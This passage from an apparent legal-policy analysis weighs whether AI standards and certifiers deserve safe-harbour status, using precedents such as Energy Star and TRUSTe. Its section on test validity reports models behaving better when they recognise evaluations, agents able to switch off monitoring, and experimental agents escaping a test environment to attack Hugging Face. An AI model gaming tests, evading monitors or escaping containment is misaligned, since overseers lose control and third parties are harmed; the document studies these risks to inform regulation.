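Riegel's pyjamas passed a flammability test that had a definite requirement, a repeatable method and an exact pass mark. The test still deserved no legal weight, because the textile industry had devised it and newspaper also passed it. Making a standard a complete defence is most dangerous when the standard is precise but worthless, since the victim cannot dispute that the company met it.

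The ban on shared default passwords does much better. In ETSI's version, device passwords "shall be unique per device or defined by the user". A tester can buy two cameras and compare their default passwords, and the product fails if any two devices share one. Good evidence also supports the rule. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory logins. A camera with its own random password would have resisted that attack, although later versions of Mirai also exploited software bugs. ETSI publishes the text for free. The rule does less well on revision, because the British regulations cite the 2020 edition and ministers must amend them to adopt a newer one.

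The password rule scores well partly because it deals with one known cause of one kind of attack. Most AI standards cover far more, so their requirements are looser.

### How the AI candidates score

Five candidates are available or in preparation: NIST's guidance, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the European standards for the EU's AI Act, and the frontier AI frameworks that developers write for themselves.

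| Standard | Definite requirement | Repeatable test | Who sets the pass mark | Evidence of less harm | Fair drafting | Free text | Revision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared default password | Yes | Yes | Standards body | Yes, for one kind of attack | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| NIST framework and profile | No | No | The company | None known | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partly | Partly | The company | None known | Partly | No | Yes |
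| EU code, safety chapter | Partly | Partly | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission | None known | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| European standards for the AI Act | Unfinished | Unfinished | Unfinished | None known | Partly | Doubtful | Yes |
| Developers' own frameworks | Varies | Seldom | The company | None known | No | Yes, with redactions | The company decides |

#### NIST's framework and its generative-AI profile

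NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists outcomes that a company should aim for. For example, a company should show before deployment that a system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". But NIST does not prescribe the tolerance, so the developer of the medical chatbot could choose to tolerate one dangerous reply in 10,000, measure one in 100,000 and report that the risk was a tenth of its tolerance.

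The generative-AI profile, which NIST added in July 2024, contains about 200 suggested actions. One is to "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and use them when deciding whether to release a system. This is closer to what a court needs, though the company still chooses the thresholds.

Both documents are voluntary. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. California's device law automatically accepts later versions of a NIST paper. If a state did the same for AI, the federal government could change the conditions of that state's safe harbour, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety.

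#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. One of its controls requires a company to "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system" and specify criteria for using them. This requirement is testable in a sense, because an auditor can check that the document exists and that staff follow it. But the standard sets no figure that the system has to reach. A company may also leave out a control if it records a justification.

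Companies can already be certified to the ISO standard, and the AI developer Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. ISO sells the text, so an injured person would have to buy it to find out what the certificate meant. In 2024, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release four other standards, most of them on toys, because their legal effects made them part of EU law.

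#### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice is for companies that supply general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 participants contributed, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter covers models powerful enough to pose large-scale risks. A signatory may release such a model only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

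The company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has less freedom than under the NIST framework. It must describe measurable levels of risk in advance, test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and give its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can challenge that reasoning and has been able to fine suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

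This makes the code the strongest of the finished candidates for catastrophic risks. It is much less useful to the man with the head injury. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but a developer could assess all four thoroughly without testing what its chatbot says about blood thinners.

#### The European standards for the AI Act

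The AI Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that would give makers of these systems a presumption of conformity. The Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This wording is unusually promising because it allows for a learned system failing at some rate and calls for the acceptable rate to be set beforehand. The standards have to turn this requirement into tests that a laboratory can run.

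The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are late. The Commission first asked for them by April 2025, and in October 2025 the standards bodies adopted measures to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026. The first to reach public consultation, prEN 18286, covers quality management, so it is largely about how a company organises its work. Even when the standards are finished, a frontier developer will not be able to rely on them for the duties on its general-purpose model, because they address high-risk systems.

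#### Developers' frameworks

Most leading developers publish a framework for managing severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. It left OpenAI to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. California now requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and comply with them, which gives the frameworks legal force.

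### Standards for a process and standards for behaviour

Two developers could follow ISO/IEC 42001 equally well and release chatbots with very different error rates. Both would have documented their tests, trained their staff and approved the result. Certification would show that they followed these processes, but a patient would learn little from it about whether to trust either chatbot.

A standard for behaviour would include a test of the model itself. Suppose a regulator wanted to be confident that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. It could require 300,000 realistic test conversations, have doctors check the replies, and fail any model that gave a dangerous one. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice in one in 100,000 conversations on average would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing.

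That test has an exact threshold, but a chatbot ten times safer, with one dangerous reply in a million, would still fail about a quarter of the time. If a developer could retake the test with fresh conversations and report only its best result, even the chatbot that erred once in 100,000 would have a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. The standard would therefore have to limit retakes or count all the results together.

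Drafters have practical reasons for preferring process standards. A general-purpose model has no single use, so nobody can list all the behaviour to test. ISO already had successful templates in its management standards for quality and information security, and auditors knew how to apply them. Committees that work by consensus can agree much more easily that every company should set a threshold than on what the threshold should be. A process standard also remains usable when a new model replaces the old one.

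If the test questions are public, developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures only how well the models handle those questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, therefore keeps some of the prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark secret. It gives its top grade to chatbots that break the benchmark's rules in fewer than one in 1,000 replies to prompts designed to provoke violations. A legislature could do something similar by publishing the method, scoring rules and threshold while an independent body kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly.

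The right kind of standard depends on the liability that the safe harbour reduces. Following a good process is direct evidence that a developer took care, so a process standard suits a presumption against negligence. But a good process does not show that the model was free of defects, so a statute that presumes a product was not defective should use a standard that measures the product.

SB 813 moved from standards for behaviour towards standards for process. The bill's "advanced" standards would have required "demonstrable outcomes" and a level of risk appropriate to a model's uses and the people it affected, according to the July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The legislature later dropped those standards, and the audits in the final law concern a company's internal controls instead.

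### Whether a test predicts behaviour in use

Some products, unlike a strip of flannelette, behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues asked several models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would have identified the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones may well be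 better at it.

Experiments reported in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggest that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from a user, when they thought they were being tested. A pass could therefore make a model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also warned that tests before release do not reliably predict how models behave afterwards.

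The same gap can also have more ordinary causes. Testers may write clearer questions than a frightened man with a headache would. A model that answers single questions well may do worse after an hour of conversation, or after a pharmacy has fine-tuned it.

Developers can narrow the gap by replaying real conversations with the users' details removed, and by monitoring models after release. Monitoring has limits too. California's attorney general says OpenAI disclosed in October that AI agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also cites a later OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

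Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from models during experiments. If that is right, a court could learn little about the danger of an experimental model from tests of the public version with its safeguards in place. A standard that applied only at release would not have covered the attack.

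Testing is still useful. A model that gives dangerous advice in a test has a real fault, and a developer that sees it and does nothing is careless. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. A statute can reflect this by having a pass create a rebuttable presumption that covers only the version and uses tested. The injured person could then rebut it with evidence of how the model behaved in public use.

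### When the developer writes the standard

#### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics:

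- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
- applying safeguards when a model reaches them;
- reviewing those safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
- using outside assessors;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out; and
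- managing the risks of using models inside the company, including models that get around human oversight.

The law thus requires a threshold but does not set one. A developer could comply by following a weak framework, but would violate the law by missing a single promise in a demanding one. The legislature made this choice knowingly. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described the new bill as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

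Revision is largely up to the developer too. It must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On its face, this would let a developer relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the change a few weeks later. It would still have to publish, by the day of release, a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to follow the framework.

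The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. An injured person cannot sue for a breach of the framework duties.

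#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An argument over one of OpenAI's coding models shows how hard it can be to enforce such a framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It said it was doing so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

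The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the rules in its own framework and therefore SB 53. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not seem to have implemented those safeguards before release.

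OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to act on its own for long periods, and it did not believe this model had that ability.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but it poses a problem for a safe harbour because OpenAI wrote the rule, decided whether the model triggered it, and published its interpretation with the release. The maker of a security camera cannot settle a doubt about the European password rules with its own interpretation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that developers are writing the standards by which others grade them, and that they tend not to keep their commitments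 when these conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning organisation and chose its examples accordingly, but it has identified a real conflict of interest.

The argument resumed after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly introduced its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. On 16 November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging, among many other things, that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

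The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though unfair competition claims in the state can rest on breaches of other statutes. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

The suit also shows that a published framework can increase a developer's liability. If a company promises strict controls, the state can compare its conduct with those promises, and a claim of deception does not depend on whether the promised level of safety was right. Developers can reduce that risk by promising less. A safe harbour for following one's own framework would add to this incentive, because developers could qualify most easily by adopting undemanding frameworks.

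A legislature that still wanted to use these frameworks could limit the damage in three ways. It could protect only developers whose frameworks met minimum thresholds set by someone else. It could apply the version that was public before the developer began its final tests, so that late changes would not count. And it could resolve any ambiguity against the developer, as courts do with insurers that draft unclear policies. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI could then have claimed protection only if it had met the stricter reading or had removed the ambiguity well before release.

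### Fixing a standard now or waiting

NIST's advice on passwords shows how a standard can preserve a mistake. In 2003 it recommended complicated passwords, and for years organisations also made their staff change them regularly. Many people made predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 at the end with a 2. NIST reversed its advice in 2017, and Bill Burr, who had written the original, said he regretted much of it. A safe harbour tied to the 2003 advice could have rewarded companies for keeping a bad practice for 14 years.

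AI methods change faster than password advice, and the people who would apply a standard are new to the job. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups, which opposed the companion bill on auditors, AB 1405, called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said there were no comprehensive standards for their work. Even among supporters of auditing, few would claim that the field is mature.

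Waiting also has drawbacks. A jury considering the man's head injury this year would have no agreed benchmark for how many conversations a developer should have tested. Companies that want to behave well do not know how much testing is enough, and less careful companies can defend themselves by pointing out that no rule exists. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee considering SB 813 that these gaps become harder to defend as AI systems grow more capable.

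In 2024 Anthropic favoured outside testing but thought it "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today", and wanted trials to find out. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high standards. His proposal is a case for regulation, which can start with an imperfect test and still let victims sue. A complete defence needs a much better test, because people harmed by a model that wrongly passed would lose their claims.

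A drafter can therefore set some requirements now, such as the age checks, reporting buttons and record-keeping duties proposed earlier. Once regulators have tried out maximum error rates for narrow uses, such as advice on particular medicines, the drafter could add those too. For broader risks, the law could let juries hear about the developer's tests but give no stronger protection until there is evidence that passing them reduces harm.

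Putting an expiry date on the protection would address much of the worry that standards will become outdated. If protection lapsed after, say, two years unless a public body renewed it, companies that wanted it would have a reason to keep the standard current. SB 53 has only a weaker version of this. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says that the state's technology department must recommend updates every year, but the legislature can ignore them.

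The attack on Hugging Face revealed a possible gap in California's SB 53, which already required large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using models internally. After the attack, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposed requirement would be more definite, because a regulator could check whether the monitoring existed.

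### International or state standards

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argues in its letter opposing SB 813 that states should not develop their own standards. Companies develop and sell AI across borders, it says, so they need rules that work in every market. International committees bring together experts from many countries and do technical research before they propose a standard. One joint committee of ISO and IEC has already published more than 20 standards related to AI.

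The association acknowledged that SB 813 tells the state agency to align its criteria with existing ones "to the extent practicable", but objected that the agency may still depart from them without showing that California needs something different. It also thought the legislature should have decided which uses of AI need outside checks before starting to designate the organisations that would do the checking. It feared that acting early could favour particular test methods before anyone knew which were best.

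Much of this is persuasive. Camera makers already benefit from a shared standard when they reuse their European test results abroad. Fifty different tests for the same model would waste money that developers could spend on safety, and few state agencies could match the expertise of an international committee.

But the case for drafting standards internationally is stronger than the case for the international standards produced so far. Companies set their own pass mark under ISO/IEC 42001. They also do so under the tools the association recommends instead of audits, which are impact assessments and risk management programmes based on NIST's framework. An ISO standard also commonly takes about three years to develop, and companies can afford to send more experts to the drafting than patients' groups can.

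A state can use international methods and fill their gaps itself. For example, it could accept an ISO method for designing and documenting tests, but set the maximum error rate itself. A developer would run the same tests for every market and compare the results with each state's threshold. Different thresholds would still be a nuisance, but much less than different tests would be. How much risk the public should accept is also a question for elected legislators more than for engineers.

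## Choosing who certifies, and when a certificate ends

Once a state has set a maximum error rate for medical chatbots, someone has to decide whether a particular chatbot meets it. There are four main candidates:

| Who certifies | Cost and speed | Independence | Who answers for a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Cheap and immediate | None | The company |
| A certifier the company hires | Moderate cost; days to months | Limited, because the company can hire a more lenient rival next time | The company if it lied; the certifier only if the law gives it a duty to the people harmed |
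| A certifier that a public body assigns or pays from a common fund | Similar cost plus administration; companies may have to wait | Better, because pleasing the company brings no extra work | The same as for a hired certifier |
| A government agency | Depends on staff and funding; often slow | No need to win customers, but open to political pressure | The company if it lied; seldom the government |

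If a government certificate barred claims against an AI developer, injured people might be unable to recover from anyone, even though government certification looks like the safest option. The government itself may be immune from claims over how it certifies. In 1984, the US Supreme Court held that the families of more than 120 people killed in a 1973 fire aboard a Boeing 707 could not sue the government over how the aviation regulator had certified the aircraft.

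### Companies that certify themselves

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. It used them to apply for Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, for 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), officials approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended.

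One of the products Energy Star approved was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Its energy figures were plausible, and probably nobody read the description. A computer monitor got the label within 30 minutes. The website for an "air cleaner" showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Real companies later tried to buy products from two of the fake manufacturers after finding them on the Energy Star website.

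Energy Star rejected none of the sixteen products that needed no outside check. Of the four that did need one, officials rejected a fan and a light bulb because the required outside bodies had not tested or certified them. They approved the air cleaner after accepting an emailed assurance that it met a safety standard, and they never answered about a string of lights. Outside testing therefore seems to have worked when officials confirmed it with the tester, though four products are too few to estimate how often it would work.

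GAO lied in its applications, so its test showed that a fraudster could get the label but did not measure how many real manufacturers had mislabelled their products. GAO also did not examine the programme's retests of products already on sale. Officials argued that the application forms deterred fraud by warning that false statements to the government were a crime, but the warning cited the wrong part of the United States Code.

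Since 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required outside certification before a product can carry the ENERGY STAR label, according to EPA's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation*. Certifiers also retest products already on the market. In many categories they must test at least 10 per cent of models every year, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*. EPA's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* says the agency can nominate up to half of the models to be tested and certifiers pick the rest at random. Certifiers must report any failure within two business days.

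EPA (2024) reports in *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* that certifiers retested 1,218 models in 2023 and that it disqualified 74, which it calls a compliance rate of 94 per cent. That is not a reliable estimate for all labelled products, because the agency chose some of the models and some of the 74 may have failed their tests in an earlier year. No comparable figure exists from before the reform. An AI law could still copy the design, in which companies pay their certifiers but do not choose which products are retested.

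#### The privacy Safe Harbor

The EU–US Safe Harbor, which began in 2000, let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they declared that they followed seven privacy principles. In 2008 the Australian consultancy Galexia checked every entry on the official list. Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008) reports these results:

- The list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members.
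- Only 348 organisations met the basic requirements of the one principle that Galexia checked, on enforcement and resolving disputes.
- Another 206 organisations claimed on their websites to be members when they were not.
- Private certification schemes had wrongly accredited 36 of those 206 as current members.

Some members had chosen a dispute procedure that few customers could afford. The American Arbitration Association, for instance, charged $120 to $1,200 an hour with a four-hour minimum, plus a $950 fee.

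Galexia examined what companies published, not how they handled people's data. Their handling may have been better or worse than their privacy policies suggested. The false claims are more troubling because a company can check its own membership in minutes.

An expiry date on a certificate does little good unless someone makes sure that expired claims are removed. In October 2009, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced settlements with six companies that had falsely claimed to be Safe Harbor certified. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six had once been members but had let their certification lapse and left the claim on their websites. The settlements, as Hunton Privacy Blog (2009) describes them, only prohibited the companies from misrepresenting their membership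 of such programmes again.

#### Connected devices

Outsiders can also check whether makers of connected devices meet some of their obligations. Since April 2024, British law has required these makers to provide a public contact point for security problems. Each year the consultancy Copper Horse surveys device makers worldwide for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, to see which publish a policy for receiving such reports. Just over a third did in 2024, up from about a quarter in 2023. Some of those makers may not sell in Britain, so the survey does not measure how many broke British law. A missing policy makes it harder to report a flaw, but it does not show that a device is insecure.

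### Certifiers paid by the companies they certify

TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software signed up to each site with a fresh email address to count the junk mail it received, then installed any programs the site offered and checked them for spyware.

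| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

One site with the TRUSTe seal, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts. Signing up to it with one email address led to 485 emails a week.

A certificate is good evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 1.7 per 1,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 3.8 per 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these rates should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

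TRUSTe disputed the conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first (TRUSTe 2006). That suggests TRUSTe did some checking, but it does not explain why the sites that passed did worse than average. A better objection was that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mostly covered privacy policies. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. His study does not show that getting a seal made any site behave worse, or how many people the bad sites harmed.

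Fees may not be the whole explanation, even though certifiers lose them if they reject an applicant. BBBOnLine also charged applicants, up to $7,000 a year compared with TRUSTe's $7,999, but it required more of them, including membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. The sites it certified did better than average, but with only 287 of them the difference could be due to chance. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman looked, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to newcomers.

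A safe harbour could make this problem worse. A careless developer expects more lawsuits than a careful one, so it has more reason to apply for legal protection. If the certifier cannot tell the two apart, the scheme may attract the developers that least deserve protection.

#### Missed annual reviews

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 for each missed review, far less than its biggest customers paid in annual fees. The final order also prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC 2015).

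The TRUSTe case shows how long a certifier could skip the checks it advertised before a regulator stopped it, but it does not show that the customers TRUSTe failed to review had broken its rules.

#### The children's privacy safe harbour

TRUSTe also ran a programme under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. COPPA lets industry groups write their own guidelines. If the FTC approves them as at least as protective as its own rule, a company that follows them counts as complying with that rule and, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*, is protected from enforcement actions under the Act.

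A programme's operator must review each member at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *TRUSTe Settles COPPA Safe Harbor Enforcement Action with NYAG* (2017). New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had not adequately checked whether sites including Hasbro.com and Roblox.com let outside companies track children. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle. It also agreed to train its assessors regularly and to make customers assess their own data collection, according to Hunton.

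Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children, some of them certified. They ran the apps on modified phones that recorded what data each app accessed and sent. A program tapped the screens at random, so no parent could have consented to the data collection. About 57 per cent of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mostly because of advertising and analytics code from other companies, and certified apps had many of the same problems. The violations are only potential because COPPA allows companies to collect some identifiers for internal purposes, and the researchers could not see what the recipients did with the data.

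In 2025 the FTC tightened the rules for these programmes. Each must now publish a list of its members and the services it has certified, and update the list every six months. A public list makes it much easier to spot false claims of membership like those Galexia found. Each programme must also give the FTC more information about complaints and discipline, and explain every three years what technology it uses to assess members. It is too early to know whether the changes have improved children's privacy.

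### Assigning the certifier

The best evidence for taking the choice of certifier away from companies comes from Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

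Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a chatbot's conduct, unless the certifier has a fixed version of the model and a clear test.

### What AI companies' promises have been worth

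In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on safety, security and public trust. Which models the commitments covered depended on when a company signed, a difference that matters to anyone drafting a trigger for an AI rule. The July version, which seven companies signed, covered models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". For the eight companies that joined in September, the commitments covered models more powerful than any the company itself had already made.

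Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored these companies and Apple, which joined later, on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on securing their models' parameters, or "weights", against theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

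A company that guarded its weights well but never explained how would also have scored zero, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The low scores show that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept an important promise, but they do not prove that thieves could easily take the models. A legislature should not give protection for such a promise unless an assessor can check it in confidence.

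The Future of Life Institute's later AI Safety Index, from December 2025, graded eight companies on their safety practices more broadly and gave none higher than a C+. The grades also reflect the Institute's own view of what companies should do, which matters because the Institute is a campaigning organisation.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to have outside audits. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included annual audits, but the state dropped them. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

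The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and can see all the material it reasonably needs. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the Illinois bill before it became law, the audit report must include:

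- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviation, with the reasons for it and recommendations where needed;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information examined;
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them; and
- the lead auditor's signature.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to a fact sheet from the technology reseller Carahsoft. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

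These are good rules for publication and access, but a clean audit may mean less than it appears to. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks. Developers write those frameworks, so a company could pass the audit by keeping undemanding promises.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law requires screening for conflicts. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

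Illinois at least does not make the audit a defence against injury claims. If an audit is too lenient, the public gets a weak report, but an injured person does not lose their claim. This makes compulsory audits a sensible first step for a state that might later want a safe harbour, since it can see what auditors find before giving their conclusions any legal weight. No audit findings will be available before 2028.

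### How to keep an AI certificate honest

A certifier first needs to examine the product people use. For the medical chatbot, that means the current weights, the hidden instructions and any tools, such as web search. The certifier also needs to see the tests the developer ran and failed. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal rules would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and an unredacted version of its latest risk report. The evaluators could publish their disagreements with the developer and comment on whether it had redacted too much, but could not reveal trade secrets.

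Anthropic also suggested paying evaluators from public money or a common fund so that they would not depend on any one developer. Assigning evaluators at random would make them more independent, but it works poorly while few are qualified. If only three firms can test models for biological weapons risks, the developer will soon know all of them, and the one selected may be the least suitable. A state could begin by letting developers choose from a list of licensed certifiers and having a public body send a second certifier to recheck a random tenth of the certificates. The common fund would pay the second certifier.

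California has begun to set up a register of auditors under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on the same day as its companion bill, SB 813. The register will come with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI called the Californian laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments. The draft Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released in June 2026, would have a federal centre license assessors and suspend those that broke the rules. Large developers would have to hire a licensed assessor for checks every six months.

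The expected penalty for cheating has to exceed what a company gains by it. In the earlier worked example, a developer that took no precautions had an expected liability of $1.5 million when victims recovered damages in 30 per cent of cases. Suppose it could escape that liability by lying to a certifier, and regulators caught one liar in ten and stripped them of protection. Lying would save the developer $1.35 million on average, so the penalty would have to be more than $13.5 million to make lying unprofitable. TRUSTe's $200,000 and Illinois's $1 million for a first violation would both be too small.

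The public should be able to look up every certificate. Each entry should give the exact model version, the uses tested, the expiry date, the certifier's name and any failed attempts. If failed attempts were not listed, a developer could go from one certifier to another until one passed its model.

#### Suing the certifier

Edelman noted that TRUSTe told people in its terms not to rely on its seals, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its own. He proposed making certifiers liable in negligence if they failed to take reasonable care.

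Some courts have allowed such claims. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst, the magazine's publisher, for carelessly endorsing the shoes.

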